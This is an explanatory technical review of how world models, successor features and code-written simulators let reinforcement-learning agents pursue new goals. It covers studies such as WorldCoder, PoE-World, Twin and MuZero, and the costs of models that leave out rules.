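The 512 training goals are also the test goals, so the Craftax results don't measure performance on goals outside the training set. LEO could not attempt such a goal, because it has no output for it. A network that takes the goal as an input can at least produce an action for an unfamiliar goal, and Matthews and colleagues name this ability to generalise between goals as an advantage of the design. In a separate maze test, LEO handled any target position by replacing it with the nearest point on a grid of trained goals. This works for positions because nearby positions require similar behaviour, but no goal about the ball is similar enough to "key next to the door" to replace it.

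### Successor features

Another way to prepare for new goals is to predict what a policy will bring about and decide later what each result is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + ...

The features φ describe what happened, and the weights w define the goal. For a given policy, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The value of the action is then

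Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent has to learn ψ from experience, but it can calculate the value for new weights by multiplication alone.

For the room, let φ₁ be 1 whenever the door is open and φ₂ be 1 whenever the ball is in a corner. Goal A has weights (1, 0) and goal B has weights (0, 1). Suppose that from the robot's current position, the program for goal A opens the door with its fifth action and the program for goal B puts the ball in a corner with its seventh. With γ = 0.9, a feature that switches on with the fifth action and stays on has a discounted total of 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + ... = 0.9⁴/0.1 = 6.56. If it switches on with the seventh action instead, the total is 5.31.

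| Policy | ψ₁ (door open) | ψ₂ (ball in a corner) | Value for weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for goal A | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| Program for goal B | 0 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

The weights (1, 1) describe a new goal, in which the open door and the ball in a corner are worth the same. At each step, the agent compares the values of taking each action and then following either program, and takes the action with the highest value. It therefore starts with program A.

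Once the door is open, the robot stands in front of it, holding the key. Continuing with program A is worth 10, because the door stays open but the ball never moves. If dropping the key and then following program B would put the ball in a corner with the ninth action, doing so is worth 10 + 4.30 = 14.30, so the robot drops the key and fetches the ball. On its own, neither program would have dropped the key at this point or achieved both results.

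Barreto and colleagues call this method generalised policy improvement. They prove that if the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy from every state. If the values are wrong by up to ε, it can be worse than the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε in this example. The combined policy may still not be the best possible one for the new goal. For example, if no old policy ever touches the ball, changing the weights will not teach the agent to fetch it.

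The larger limit is that the reward must be linear in the features. Suppose the agent should earn a reward of 1 for having the ball in a corner, but only while the door is open. The reward should be 0 when just one of the two features is 1, so both weights must be 0. But the reward should be 1 when both features are 1, and two weights of 0 can't add up to 1. A designer could add a third feature for the combination, but would have to anticipate the need for it before the agent learns ψ. With a separate feature for each of the room's 67,500 states, any reward that depends on the state would be linear, but ψ would contain 67,500 numbers for every state and action.

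*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes forward-backward representations, a method that learns the features from data instead. One network summarises where a policy will go from a given state and action, and another summarises the states it may visit. Multiplying the two summaries gives an estimate of how much time the policy will spend in each state. Given a new reward function, the method averages the state summaries, weighted by reward, and uses the result to select a policy without further experience.

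This removes the need to design features by hand, but the summaries still have a limited length. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the policy is guaranteed to be optimal for rewards that are linear in the learned features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that some weaker guarantees hold for other rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the method to objectives that are not linear rewards. In theory it can retrieve every policy, but only with infinitely long summaries, so in practice it finds a narrower set.

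### Kinds of goals that were not in training

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested how six methods handle a new kind of goal. They trained all six on the same recordings of a moving dot, without rewards, and varied the quality of the recordings. Four methods learned goal-conditioned policies. The fifth, HILP, is meant for a broader range of tasks. It mapped states into a space where distance reflected the number of steps from one state to another, and learned a policy that could move in any direction in that space. The sixth, PLDM, learned a world model and used a planner.

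PLDM's model is latent, meaning it predicts a short list of numbers summarising the next image instead of the image itself. The planner searches for actions whose predicted summaries are close to the summary of the goal.

In the basic task, the dot had to reach a random position in another room. With good recordings, PLDM succeeded 79.6% of the time, the goal-conditioned policies 86% to 96%, and HILP 100%. When none of the recordings showed the dot passing through the door, the goal-conditioned policies fell to between 8% and 26%, because they had never learned to connect a start in one room with a goal in the other. PLDM did better, at 34%, and HILP still succeeded every time.

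Sobal and colleagues then changed the task from reaching a position to avoiding a pursuer. The goal-conditioned policies could not be used for this task, because their goal input can only specify a position to reach. Another program could keep giving them distant positions as goals, but that program would then be making the important decisions. For PLDM, they only reversed the sign of the planner's objective, so that it maximised the distance from the pursuer. For HILP, they reversed the direction of movement. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept further from the pursuer.

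PLDM was also the only method that reliably solved new mazes after training on as few as five layouts, although all six could solve a single fixed maze. But evaluating it took about 100 times as long as evaluating the other methods. All of these tests involved a dot moving on a flat surface, so the ranking may not hold for a robot arm.

A learned model helps less if nobody tells the agent what the new goal is. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, with a nearly identical agent that had no model. On new levels of 16 video games, MuZero scored 0.50 and the other agent 0.36. After training on ten robot tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks. On new tasks, it succeeded in only 26.5% of attempts, and the agent without a model in 6.8%. MuZero learns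 its reward predictions from the training tasks, so its planner kept using them when the task changed. PLDM's planner, by contrast, received the new objective directly.

### Programs that read the goal

Programs that read the goal, as the block-stacking policies do, may need much less training than networks. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* tested this on BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid tasks in which an agent follows written instructions. The programs succeeded in 99.3% of tests on average, while the best of six neural methods reached 65.3%. When the task was to put one object next to another, the programs always succeeded, and no neural method succeeded in more than 19% of tests. The neural methods had learned from recorded demonstrations, but the coding agent also solved all six tasks without any.

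It could do this because it had read the source code, which defines the tasks and when each is complete. The tests used new random seeds for the same six tasks, so they measured how well the programs handled new instances of familiar kinds of goals. An instruction the game could not generate would probably have required new code.

Jiang and colleagues tried such a change with a robot that watched a person write a digit and then copied it. They asked the coding agent, in words, to make the robot copy handwritten letters too, and gave it no new demonstrations. The agent rewrote the code that recognises pen strokes so that it followed the tip of the marker, and used the old recordings of digits to work out when the marker was touching the board. The robot then copied all 11 letters of "Pixel Policy". The original program could not have done this, but most of what the agent had learned about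 drawing still applied.

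## How does a world model written as code serve many goals?

In 2024, Tang and colleagues built WorldCoder, an agent that learns an unfamiliar world by having a language model write a Python program that predicts it. The program can serve many goals because the goal is in a separate function. The agent also checks that its planner can find a route to a reward, and this check mattered when the goal changed.

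### Two constraints on one program

The agent sees the state as a set of objects, each with a name, a position and other fields, such as whether a door is locked. It receives the goal in words, but nobody tells it the rules of the world. It needs one function for transitions and another for rewards. For goal A, they might look like this:

```python
def transition(state, action):
    ...                                   # how the room works
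    return next_state

def reward_func(state, action, next_state):   # "open the door"
    done = next_state.door == "open"
    return (1 if done else 0), done
```

`reward_func` returns true as its second value once the robot reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Tang and colleagues ask the language model for separate functions to encourage it to keep the rules of the world apart from the goal.

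The agent records every step it takes, and its program has to meet two constraints:

- Fit: for every recorded step, the program predicts exactly the next state and reward that followed, and whether the episode ended.
- Optimism: according to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a positive reward.

A program can fit the record and still be useless for planning. After a few random moves in the room, the robot has probably never toggled the door while holding the key. A program in which nothing opens the door would therefore fit the record, but the planner would find no route to the goal. The optimism constraint rules this program out, so the language model has to write one that includes a guess about how the robot could earn the reward. The robot then tests the guess by following the planner's route. If the guess is wrong, the failed attempt is added to the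 record, and the fit constraint rules the guess out.

The whole procedure looks like this:

1. Take ten random actions and record what happens.
2. If the program violates either constraint, show it to GPT-4 along with recorded steps it gets wrong, and ask for a repair. Repeat until both constraints hold.
3. Plan with the program and take the first action of the plan. (One time in twenty, take a random action instead.)
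4. Record the result and return to step 2.

Step 2 usually produces several drafts. A search method chooses which draft to repair next, favouring those that come closer to meeting the constraints and those it has not repaired often. In simple worlds, the planner calculates the value of every option up to a fixed depth. In harder worlds, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

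### Guessing, trying and repairing

In one of the MiniGrid games, the agent must pick up a box behind a locked door. Tang and colleagues describe how WorldCoder learned this game from scratch.

The agent's random actions achieved nothing except turning on the spot, so the first program that fitted the record had rules only for turning. To meet the optimism constraint, the language model added a rule for moving forward, which the agent had never managed to do. The rule was nearly right, but it ignored locked doors. When the agent tried to walk through one and failed, the language model added the exception.

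Next, the language model made up rules for picking things up, dropping them and toggling doors. Its pickup rule required the agent to stand on an object's square, but when the agent tried to step onto the key, it could not. The first revision, which let the agent pick up an object in front of it, was correct. After more repairs the agent could open the door, but then it tried to pick up the box while still holding the key. From this failure, the language model inferred that the agent had to drop the key first.

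All of this took at most 100 actions. Without the optimism constraint, WorldCoder failed at the game. PPO, a standard neural method, had not received enough rewards to learn from after 300 million actions.

### A limit on the number of actions

Tang and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the diameter of the world, which is the number of actions on the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the logical dimensionality of the set of programs the agent might write. It is the size of the largest collection of observations in which none is redundant, meaning that for each observation, some program in the set explains all the others but not that one.

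The proof relies on both constraints. A program that meets them always gives the planner a route to a reward. When the agent follows the route, either it reaches the goal or something happens that the program did not predict. Each unpredicted outcome is an observation that earlier observations did not imply, so there can be at most K of them, and the agent needs at most D actions to find each one. The final, successful attempt takes at most D more.

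Suppose the language model has worked out all the rules of the room except the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the key opens the door, and each surprise reveals one answer. There are 1,024 possible programs, but K is only 10. If we remove the lamp and let toggling both open and close the door, no two states of the room are more than 60 actions apart. The robot then needs at most 60 × 11 = 660 actions.

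The theorem assumes a perfect planner, a correct program among those the agent might write, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both constraints. Its bound counts actions in the world, not calls to the language model. The proof also assumes that a planned route is never longer than D. If a program omits a real shortcut, the planned route could be longer than D, and the agent might then need more actions than the bound allows.

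### Changing only the goal

Tang and colleagues tested transfer by giving the agent five MiniGrid environments in order. The third column shows how they label each change.

| Environment | Instruction | What is new | New experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty room | "get to the green goal square" | Everything | Yes |
| 2. Door and key | "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" | Dynamics | A little |
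| 3. Unlock | "open the door" | Goal only | None |
| 4. Fetch | "fetch a green ball" | Goal and dynamics | A little |
| 5. Unlock and pick up | "pick up the red box" | Dynamics | A little |

(The instruction changes in the fifth environment too, so that step does not isolate the dynamics as cleanly as its label suggests.)

In the third environment, the agent had no reward function for "open the door", so no plan under its program led to a reward, which violated the optimism constraint. In response, the language model wrote a new reward function, using those for earlier goals as examples. The transition function already had rules for keys and doors, and the agent followed the new instruction without further experience.

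Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which asked GPT-4 for a new reward function but did not enforce the optimism constraint. It did much worse at the same step, although in principle a new reward function should be enough. GPT-4 made mistakes in the reward functions, and the constraint meant that a faulty one went back for repair if the planner could not reach a reward.

This is direct evidence that a world model can take on a new goal, but the test is small. Only one step changes the goal and nothing else, and the new goal was already part of the old task, because the agent had to open the door in the second environment to reach the green square. A harder test would have used a goal the agent had never had a reason to pursue, such as leaving the key in a corner.

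AutumnBench comes closer to this. It has 43 worlds and reveals the goal only after the agent has finished exploring. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, 517 people did substantially better than five leading AI models of 2025 across the benchmark's three kinds of task. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and revised their beliefs. The models could represent the world in any way, so the result doesn't show how well code world models would do.

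### Sokoban, and what WorldCoder assumes

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, WorldCoder built a working model within its first 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder then used the same model to solve levels with more boxes than it had seen. These levels tested the model in new situations but kept the same goal.

GPT-4's training data surely included text about Sokoban, but ReAct, which calls the language model at every move, still solved only 15% of basic levels, and it costs more the longer the game lasts. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to build its world model, which cost around $15, and needed no more calls after that. When Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working if a box blocks them, WorldCoder learned those rules as well.

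It could not solve levels with five or more boxes. Its model of the game was good enough, but the planner could not search far enough ahead.

WorldCoder also makes two assumptions that most real-world settings don't meet. It assumes that states are symbolic and discrete, so another system must first turn camera images into a list of objects. It also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic. If the robot took the same action in the same state twice and the lamp came on only once, no deterministic program could fit both records.

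*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) covered 18 environments, including continuous ones, but it put transitions and rewards in a single function and tested only the original objectives.

### Many small programs instead of one

A single program becomes harder to write as the world gets more complicated. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key, WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines of code, which wrongly predicted that the player could fly. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead used hundreds of small programs, totalling more than 4,000 lines. Each program covers a single rule, such as "touching a skull kills the player".

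Each small program, or expert, turns its rule into probabilities. If it sets the player's speed to −2, then −2 gets a high probability and other speeds get low ones. An expert with nothing to predict about an object gives every possibility the same probability. The model then multiplies the experts' probabilities together:

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × ...

The weights θ determine how much each expert counts, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An expert that gives every outcome the same probability has no effect, because it multiplies them all by the same number. You can therefore add a rule for a new object without editing the old ones.

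The method can also handle the lamp. Suppose one expert gives "on" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "off" a probability of 0.9. If both experts have a weight of 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 for "on" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "off", so each has a probability of one half.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues build the model from a demonstration of less than a minute. A language model looks at short stretches of it, describes possible causes of each change in words, and turns each cause into a small program, called an expert. An optimiser chooses the experts' weights to make the recorded observations most likely, and the method deletes experts whose weight is close to zero. This tends to remove made-up rules. WorldCoder's program had included bullets that don't exist in the game, and there was no simple way to reduce the influence of one bad rule. As the agent plays, the method adds more experts and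 fits the weights again.

Multiplying probabilities can still allow impossible scenes, such as a player standing in mid-air, so the model also learns constraints that exclude them. The constraints hardly changed how often its predictions were exactly right, but they raised the number of successful plans in Montezuma's Revenge from 2 to 5 out of 9.

The main test was whether the models would work on rearranged versions of the games: Pong with three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma's Revenge with more ladders and skulls. The agents received no demonstration of these versions but could practise for up to 3,000 steps. Only PoE-World reached the key in either version of Montezuma's Revenge; PPO never reached it in 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average in the original and 14 in the new version. WorldCoder did worse, losing by 17 and 19, but PPO did far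 better after 20 million steps, winning the original by 17.

The goals stayed the same in these new levels, where the player still had to get the ball past an opponent or reach the key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also did not try to learn the reward function. Their planner accepts goals of the form "touch this object", so it could presumably plan a route to a ladder as easily as to a key. A goal such as "stay alive for as long as possible" would need a different planner, because this one measures progress by the distance to the target object.

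### From a rulebook to a simulator

Board and card games are easier to model because they come with written rules. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches, and asked for a Python simulator. The simulator has functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, the payoffs and the end of the game. An automatic test compares the simulator's predictions with the recorded matches, and the language model repairs the code until the code passes or the model runs out of attempts.

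In card games, a player can't see the other hands and so doesn't know the current state. Lehrach and colleagues therefore had the language model write another function, which makes up a possible history of the game consistent with everything the player has seen. The planner can then search from the state at the end of that history.

They tested the method on ten games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini could not have read about them. The planner ran 1,000 simulations before each move and played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. In all five games without hidden information, the planner won more often than Gemini and played about as well as a planner that used the game's true code. It beat or matched Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information.

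Some simulators were much harder to write than others. The one for Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, took four or five calls to the language model on average. The one for gin rummy used all 500 allowed calls and still predicted only about three quarters of the test transitions correctly, probably because the game's scoring has so many stages. The agent still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

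Each of the ten games had its own simulator, and the agent played each game for its original objective. The study therefore shows that the method works for new games, but it does not show that one simulator can serve several goals. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has a well-known variant in which the player who gets three in a row loses. The legal moves and the states they lead to are the same in both versions, so one simulator could serve both goals if only the payoffs were swapped.

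However, for two of the games, Lehrach and colleagues also used a function, written by Gemini, that estimates how good a position is. Such a function depends on the goal, so the one for ordinary tic-tac-toe would steer the planner towards losing positions in the variant. For the other games, they used random playouts, in which the simulator plays a position to the end with random moves and checks the result. Random playouts adapt to the new payoffs automatically.

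Smaller language models can write such simulators too. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a separate function again computes the payoffs, and tree search can use a correct simulator without further training.

### Learning a world without knowing the goal

In all the studies so far, the agent got its goal from a person or from the game's score. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games, hides both the rules and the goal. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) adapts WorldCoder's approach to these games. (Kevin Ellis worked on WorldCoder, PoE-World and Twin.) A coding agent writes one function that predicts the next grid and another that checks whether the level is complete.

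Twin applies WorldCoder's fit constraint strictly, so the agent may not make a move until its program reproduces every move it has made so far. It turns the optimism constraint into a search for possible goals. If the program fits but the planner finds no route to a goal, the planner looks for reachable states that might be progress, such as one where a colour disappears. The coding agent turns the best candidate into a goal function, and the planner sends the player there. The guess was right if the level ends. If the player reaches the state and nothing happens, Twin never tries that candidate again.

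Twin completed 179 of 183 levels, while the same coding agent without the world model and planner completed 148. Twin's programs correctly predicted every cell of the next grid for 79% of previously unseen situations and actions. Twin's first guess about the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed.

In one of the exceptions, Twin's predictions were 92% accurate, but it could not work out the goal of the sixth level. One game in which the goal was hard to find accounted for 24% of all the tokens used in the experiment. Skoutnev and colleagues conclude that the goal is harder to learn than the dynamics, because every move tests the predicted dynamics, but only a completed level confirms a goal.

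Twin shows that a world model can be reused on new levels of the same game, which share most of their rules and differ in layout. It was not assigned a new goal in a world it already understood. An agent can also do well without an explicit world model. Skoutnev and colleagues cite Prime Agent, which does not set out to model the game and completed 179 levels, though with a different language model, Claude Opus 5.

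### What a new goal still costs

The optimism constraint catches only some mistakes in the reward function for a new goal. Suppose we ask the robot to put the ball in a corner, and the language model writes a function that rewards the robot for standing in a corner holding the ball. The planner can reach that state, so the constraint is satisfied, but the robot will stand there without ever dropping the ball.

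WorldCoder would detect this mistake because its environments report the true reward, and the fit constraint would then require the code to be corrected. A household robot usually gets no such signal, so someone would have to find the mistake by reading the reward function, which is often only a line or two long, or by watching what the robot did.

The world model must also be accurate in the states the agent reaches when it pursues a new goal. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested this by changing the goals in environments commonly used for learned world models. A model trained on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, did poorly at Avoid-T, which requires only ordinary movement. Each state and action in Avoid-T was familiar on its own, but the combinations were new. Code has an advantage here if its rules are general, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a program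 can pass tests on random play and still lack a rule that rarely applies but decides games.

The other drawback is the computation that planning takes. Even this tiny room has 33,750 states without the lamp, so a planner that never examines the same state twice may need up to 236,250 calls to `world_model` to find a route to goal B. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Reaching the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 actions with eight choices each, so there are at least 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

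Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid searching all of these by planning in two stages. Their planner first uses the world model to work out which objects the player can reach from which others, and finds a route from object to object. It then chooses individual moves. Even so, they sometimes used around 100 processors at once, and most runs took up to 24 hours. Dong, Zheng and colleagues report in *Mind-Studio* (2026) that PoE-World's planner did not finish a single game of Montezuma's Revenge within their time limit, given as one hour in one place and eight hours in another. They replaced it with a language model that chose moves after seeing the predicted result of each.

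*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) also plans in stages, but has the language model write the upper level, a set of abstract actions in PDDL on top of a Python world model. WorldCoder has only the Python world model, without the abstract actions.

How often the agent has to plan depends on the world. In a deterministic world, it can plan a whole route once and follow it until a prediction fails, as Twin does. Against an opponent or with random events, it has to plan again at almost every decision, so Lehrach and colleagues' agent ran its 1,000 simulations before each move.

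Another option is to use the world model to produce a policy for the new goal. Piriyakulkij and colleagues trained a neural policy inside their model before letting it play the real game. The policy then needed 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, compared with a million for a policy without this training. A coding agent can also write a policy as a program from the world's source code, as in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*. Once produced, either kind of policy can act without planning at every decision, but a new goal requires a new policy.

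## Can a world model leave out detail too, and what does that cost?

A world model can also leave things out. If the robot only ever has to open the door, we can delete the ball and the lamp from the model of the room:

```python
def model_A(s, action):               # robot, key and door only
    n = copy(s)
    if action in MOVES:
        n.robot = move(s.robot, action)
    elif action == "pickup" and s.robot == s.key:
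        n.holding, n.key = "key", None
    elif action == "drop" and s.holding == "key":
        n.holding, n.key = None, s.robot
    elif action == "toggle" and s.holding == "key" and s.robot == DOORSTEP:
        n.door = "open"
    return n
```

This model has 1,300 states (25 squares for the robot × 26 places for the key × 2 door states) instead of 67,500. Leaving out the ball also means that a planner needs at most 9,100 calls to find a route, down from 236,250.

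The trimmed model's only mistake is to predict that a "pickup" on the ball's square does nothing, when in fact it fills the robot's hand. This doesn't affect a planner that looks for the shortest plan, because it would never spend a step on an action that the model predicts will do nothing. Other planners sample random sequences of actions and follow the best one they find, which could include a pickup on the ball's square. The robot would then reach the key with the ball in its hand, and the model would keep predicting that the next attempt to pick up the key will work. Whether we can safely leave out the ball therefore depends on the planner as well as the goal.

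### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined when such omissions are harmless. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a calculation that many algorithms repeat until their estimates of value settle. Take a policy and a function v that gives each state a number. The update for state s is the average of

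R(s, a) + γ · v(s′)

over the actions a that the policy might take and the next states s′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

Let the policy be the program for goal A, and let v be the value of each state under that program, with γ = 0.9. If the robot is five actions from opening the door, its state has a value of 6.56 and the next state has a value of 7.29. In the full model, the lamp may be on or off in the next state, but the value is 7.29 either way, so the update is 0 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. `model_A` predicts a single next state, also with a value of 7.29, so it gives the same update.

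This works only because the program ignores the lamp. A policy that moved only while the lamp was on would open the door sooner if the lamp was on more often, so a model would need the probability that the lamp is on to predict that policy's value correctly.

If we now ask for goal B, `reward_B` can't run on `model_A` because the state has no ball. Suppose we put the ball's position back but not the rules for moving it. The robot stands on the ball's square, four actions from the goal: pick up, move, move, drop. Under the program for goal B, this state has a value of 7.29 and the state after the pickup has a value of 8.10. The full model gives an update of 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29. The trimmed model predicts that the pickup changes nothing, so its update is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. No sequence of actions in the trimmed model moves the ball, so the planner gives every plan the same score and has no basis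 for choosing one.

### Why more goals leave fewer models

Every policy or function we add to the sets adds a condition the model must meet, so the number of acceptable models can fall but never rise. Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast it falls when the rewards are known. A complete model of the room has about 32 billion probabilities. One policy and one function give one equation per state, or 67,500 equations. Seven policies, each of which always takes a different one of the seven actions, cover all the others, because any policy's update is a weighted average of theirs. With those seven policies and 67,500 functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others, only the true model is left.

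Realistic lists of goals fall far short of that. If each of 1,000 goals contributed one function, up to 98.5% of the numbers could still be free. Some goals add no conditions. For a fixed policy, the value of a goal that rewards both the open door and the ball in a corner is the sum of the values for A and B, so a model that gives the right updates for A and B also gives the right update for the sum.

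*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) shows that an agent trained on diverse rewards implicitly encodes the environment's transition probabilities. This fits the theorems on extracting a world model from a policy with many goals.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosened the definition so that a model only has to give each policy in the set the right long-run value and can get other updates wrong. They proved that if a model does this for every deterministic policy, any policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the real world.

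Such a model can still be badly wrong about how the world works. In a grid world with four rooms, one such model moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. It still gave every policy the right value because its errors cancelled out for the reward function being used, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for a different one.

### MuZero

The best-known model of this kind is part of MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, whereas MuZero learns its own model, using three neural networks. The first turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and an action, and predicts the next list and the reward. The third uses a list to estimate the state's value and suggest promising actions. A tree search then plans using only these lists.

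*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the lists need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observations. Training compares the model's predicted rewards, values and suggested actions over several steps with the rewards the agent received and the results of its searches. Nothing in this training would make the lists include information about a lamp that never affected the score.

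With some simplifications, Grimm and colleagues showed that reducing MuZero's training error also reduces its error in proper value equivalence, but only for the agent's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy. When they added the agent's past policies to the training, the agent's scores on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

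He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's model works for other policies. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total.

For an agent's usual behaviour, the model's predictions were almost exact over a few steps but got worse over longer sequences, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. He and colleagues also tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four actions in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agents learned later. Planning for longer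 with an early model would therefore probably not have found those better policies.

MuZero's search normally favours the actions that the third network suggests. He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the network's value estimates with random play in the model. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. It partly worked with the pole, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. The suggestions therefore save time and also keep the search in places where the model is accurate. A new goal could easily lead the search out of those places, although He and colleagues did not test any new goals.

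*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) directly measured what a model stores. The experiment trained a model similar to DreamerV3, a widely used neural world model, on images that mixed four slowly changing quantities with a much more prominent distraction. When the model had to predict a single value that depended on the four quantities, a simple readout of its internal state recovered only 10% of their variation, compared with 76.5% when the model had to predict all four. With one to four independent targets, the model stored exactly as many quantities as it had targets.

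Vakalis also found that a model needs no separate target for a detail it already has to store to reconstruct its images. A model trained on images may therefore keep more detail than its rewards require, which makes it less efficient for its current goal but more useful if the goal changes.

Researchers still use value equivalence to make models simpler. *VPFlow* (2026) applies it to agents that have to reach different goals. Its model can predict the wrong state as long as that state has the right value for the current goal.

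### A model that passed its test and lost

A world model can also lack a detail by accident. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, published in July 2026, measured the harm this does in a chess-like game from the study by Lehrach and colleagues, played on a 5-by-5 board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. The experiment added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins.

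This rule decided only 2.5% of random games, because most ended much sooner. Games between planners lasted longer, and 28% reached the limit in one measurement and 43% in another.

The usual test of a code world model is to play random games and check that the model predicts every move correctly. A model without the extra rule can score 100% on this test if the rule doesn't decide any of the sampled games. Such models were also at least 98% accurate on the states their own planners visited, because the rule affects less than 1% of those states.

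*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* measured the effect of the missing rule alone by using a handwritten model that was correct in every other way. A planner with this model played 2,400 games against the same planner with the full rules. It scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules. Omitting the rule therefore lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points.

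Models written by GPT-5.4-mini did worse. When it was given rules that left out the extra rule, nine of the 20 models it wrote passed the test. None of the games used to test those nine had been decided by the extra rule. The nine won 34.5% of their matches, about 15 percentage points less than the fair baseline, probably because they had other small faults. When GPT-5.4-mini was given the complete rules, all 20 models passed, and they won 47.1% of their matches.

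A simple formula gives the expected harm. Let the rarity r be the probability that the rule decides a random game. One random game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The faulty model then passes, and using it costs the play cost. Therefore

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

The table shows the danger for a play cost of 0.091. The second column covers the rule in the experiment, and the third covers a rule 25 times rarer.

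| Random games in the test | Rule decides 2.5% of them | Rule decides 0.1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.0006 | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.033 |

It takes about 3/r games to have a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once, or 120 games for the more common rule and 3,000 for the rarer one.

Both columns use the same play cost, which is an approximation, but the experiment gives it some support. Raising the move limit from 30 to 100 cut the share of random games that reached the limit from 44% to 7%, while the share of games between planners that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%. A rule can therefore come up much less often in tests without becoming less important in real play.

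*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also proves that the play cost cannot exceed the probability that the planner queries the model about a situation where the model is wrong. Until that happens, the game goes exactly as it would with a correct model, so an error the planner never encounters is harmless, however large it is. In this precise sense, the planner helps determine what is relevant.

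### Why more examples did not repair the model

If the rule decides none of the sampled games, a model with the rule and a model without it fit the sample equally well. A learner couldn't tell from those games alone which model is right, and would need the written rules or a good guess.

But the language models also left out the rule when their data included examples of it. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version each wrote 20 world models from incomplete rules and 200 random games, a sample that would include the rule more than 99% of the time. All 40 world models lacked it, even after the language models revised their code using further games. In another attempt, the language models were given 54 moves from real games in which the rule decided the result, and still didn't add it. When GPT-5.4 revised its code to fit 120 artificial positions, the code's accuracy fell to 0.4%.

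One possible explanation was that the error messages cut off important information, including the correct result. After the experimenter fixed this, all 12 new models still lacked the rule, though most got everything else right. In a small additional test, Claude Sonnet noticed the conflicting results but followed the incomplete rules it had been given, reasoning that scoring those games as draws matched them. When GPT-5.4-mini received the missing rule in words, it wrote a correct model on its first attempt.

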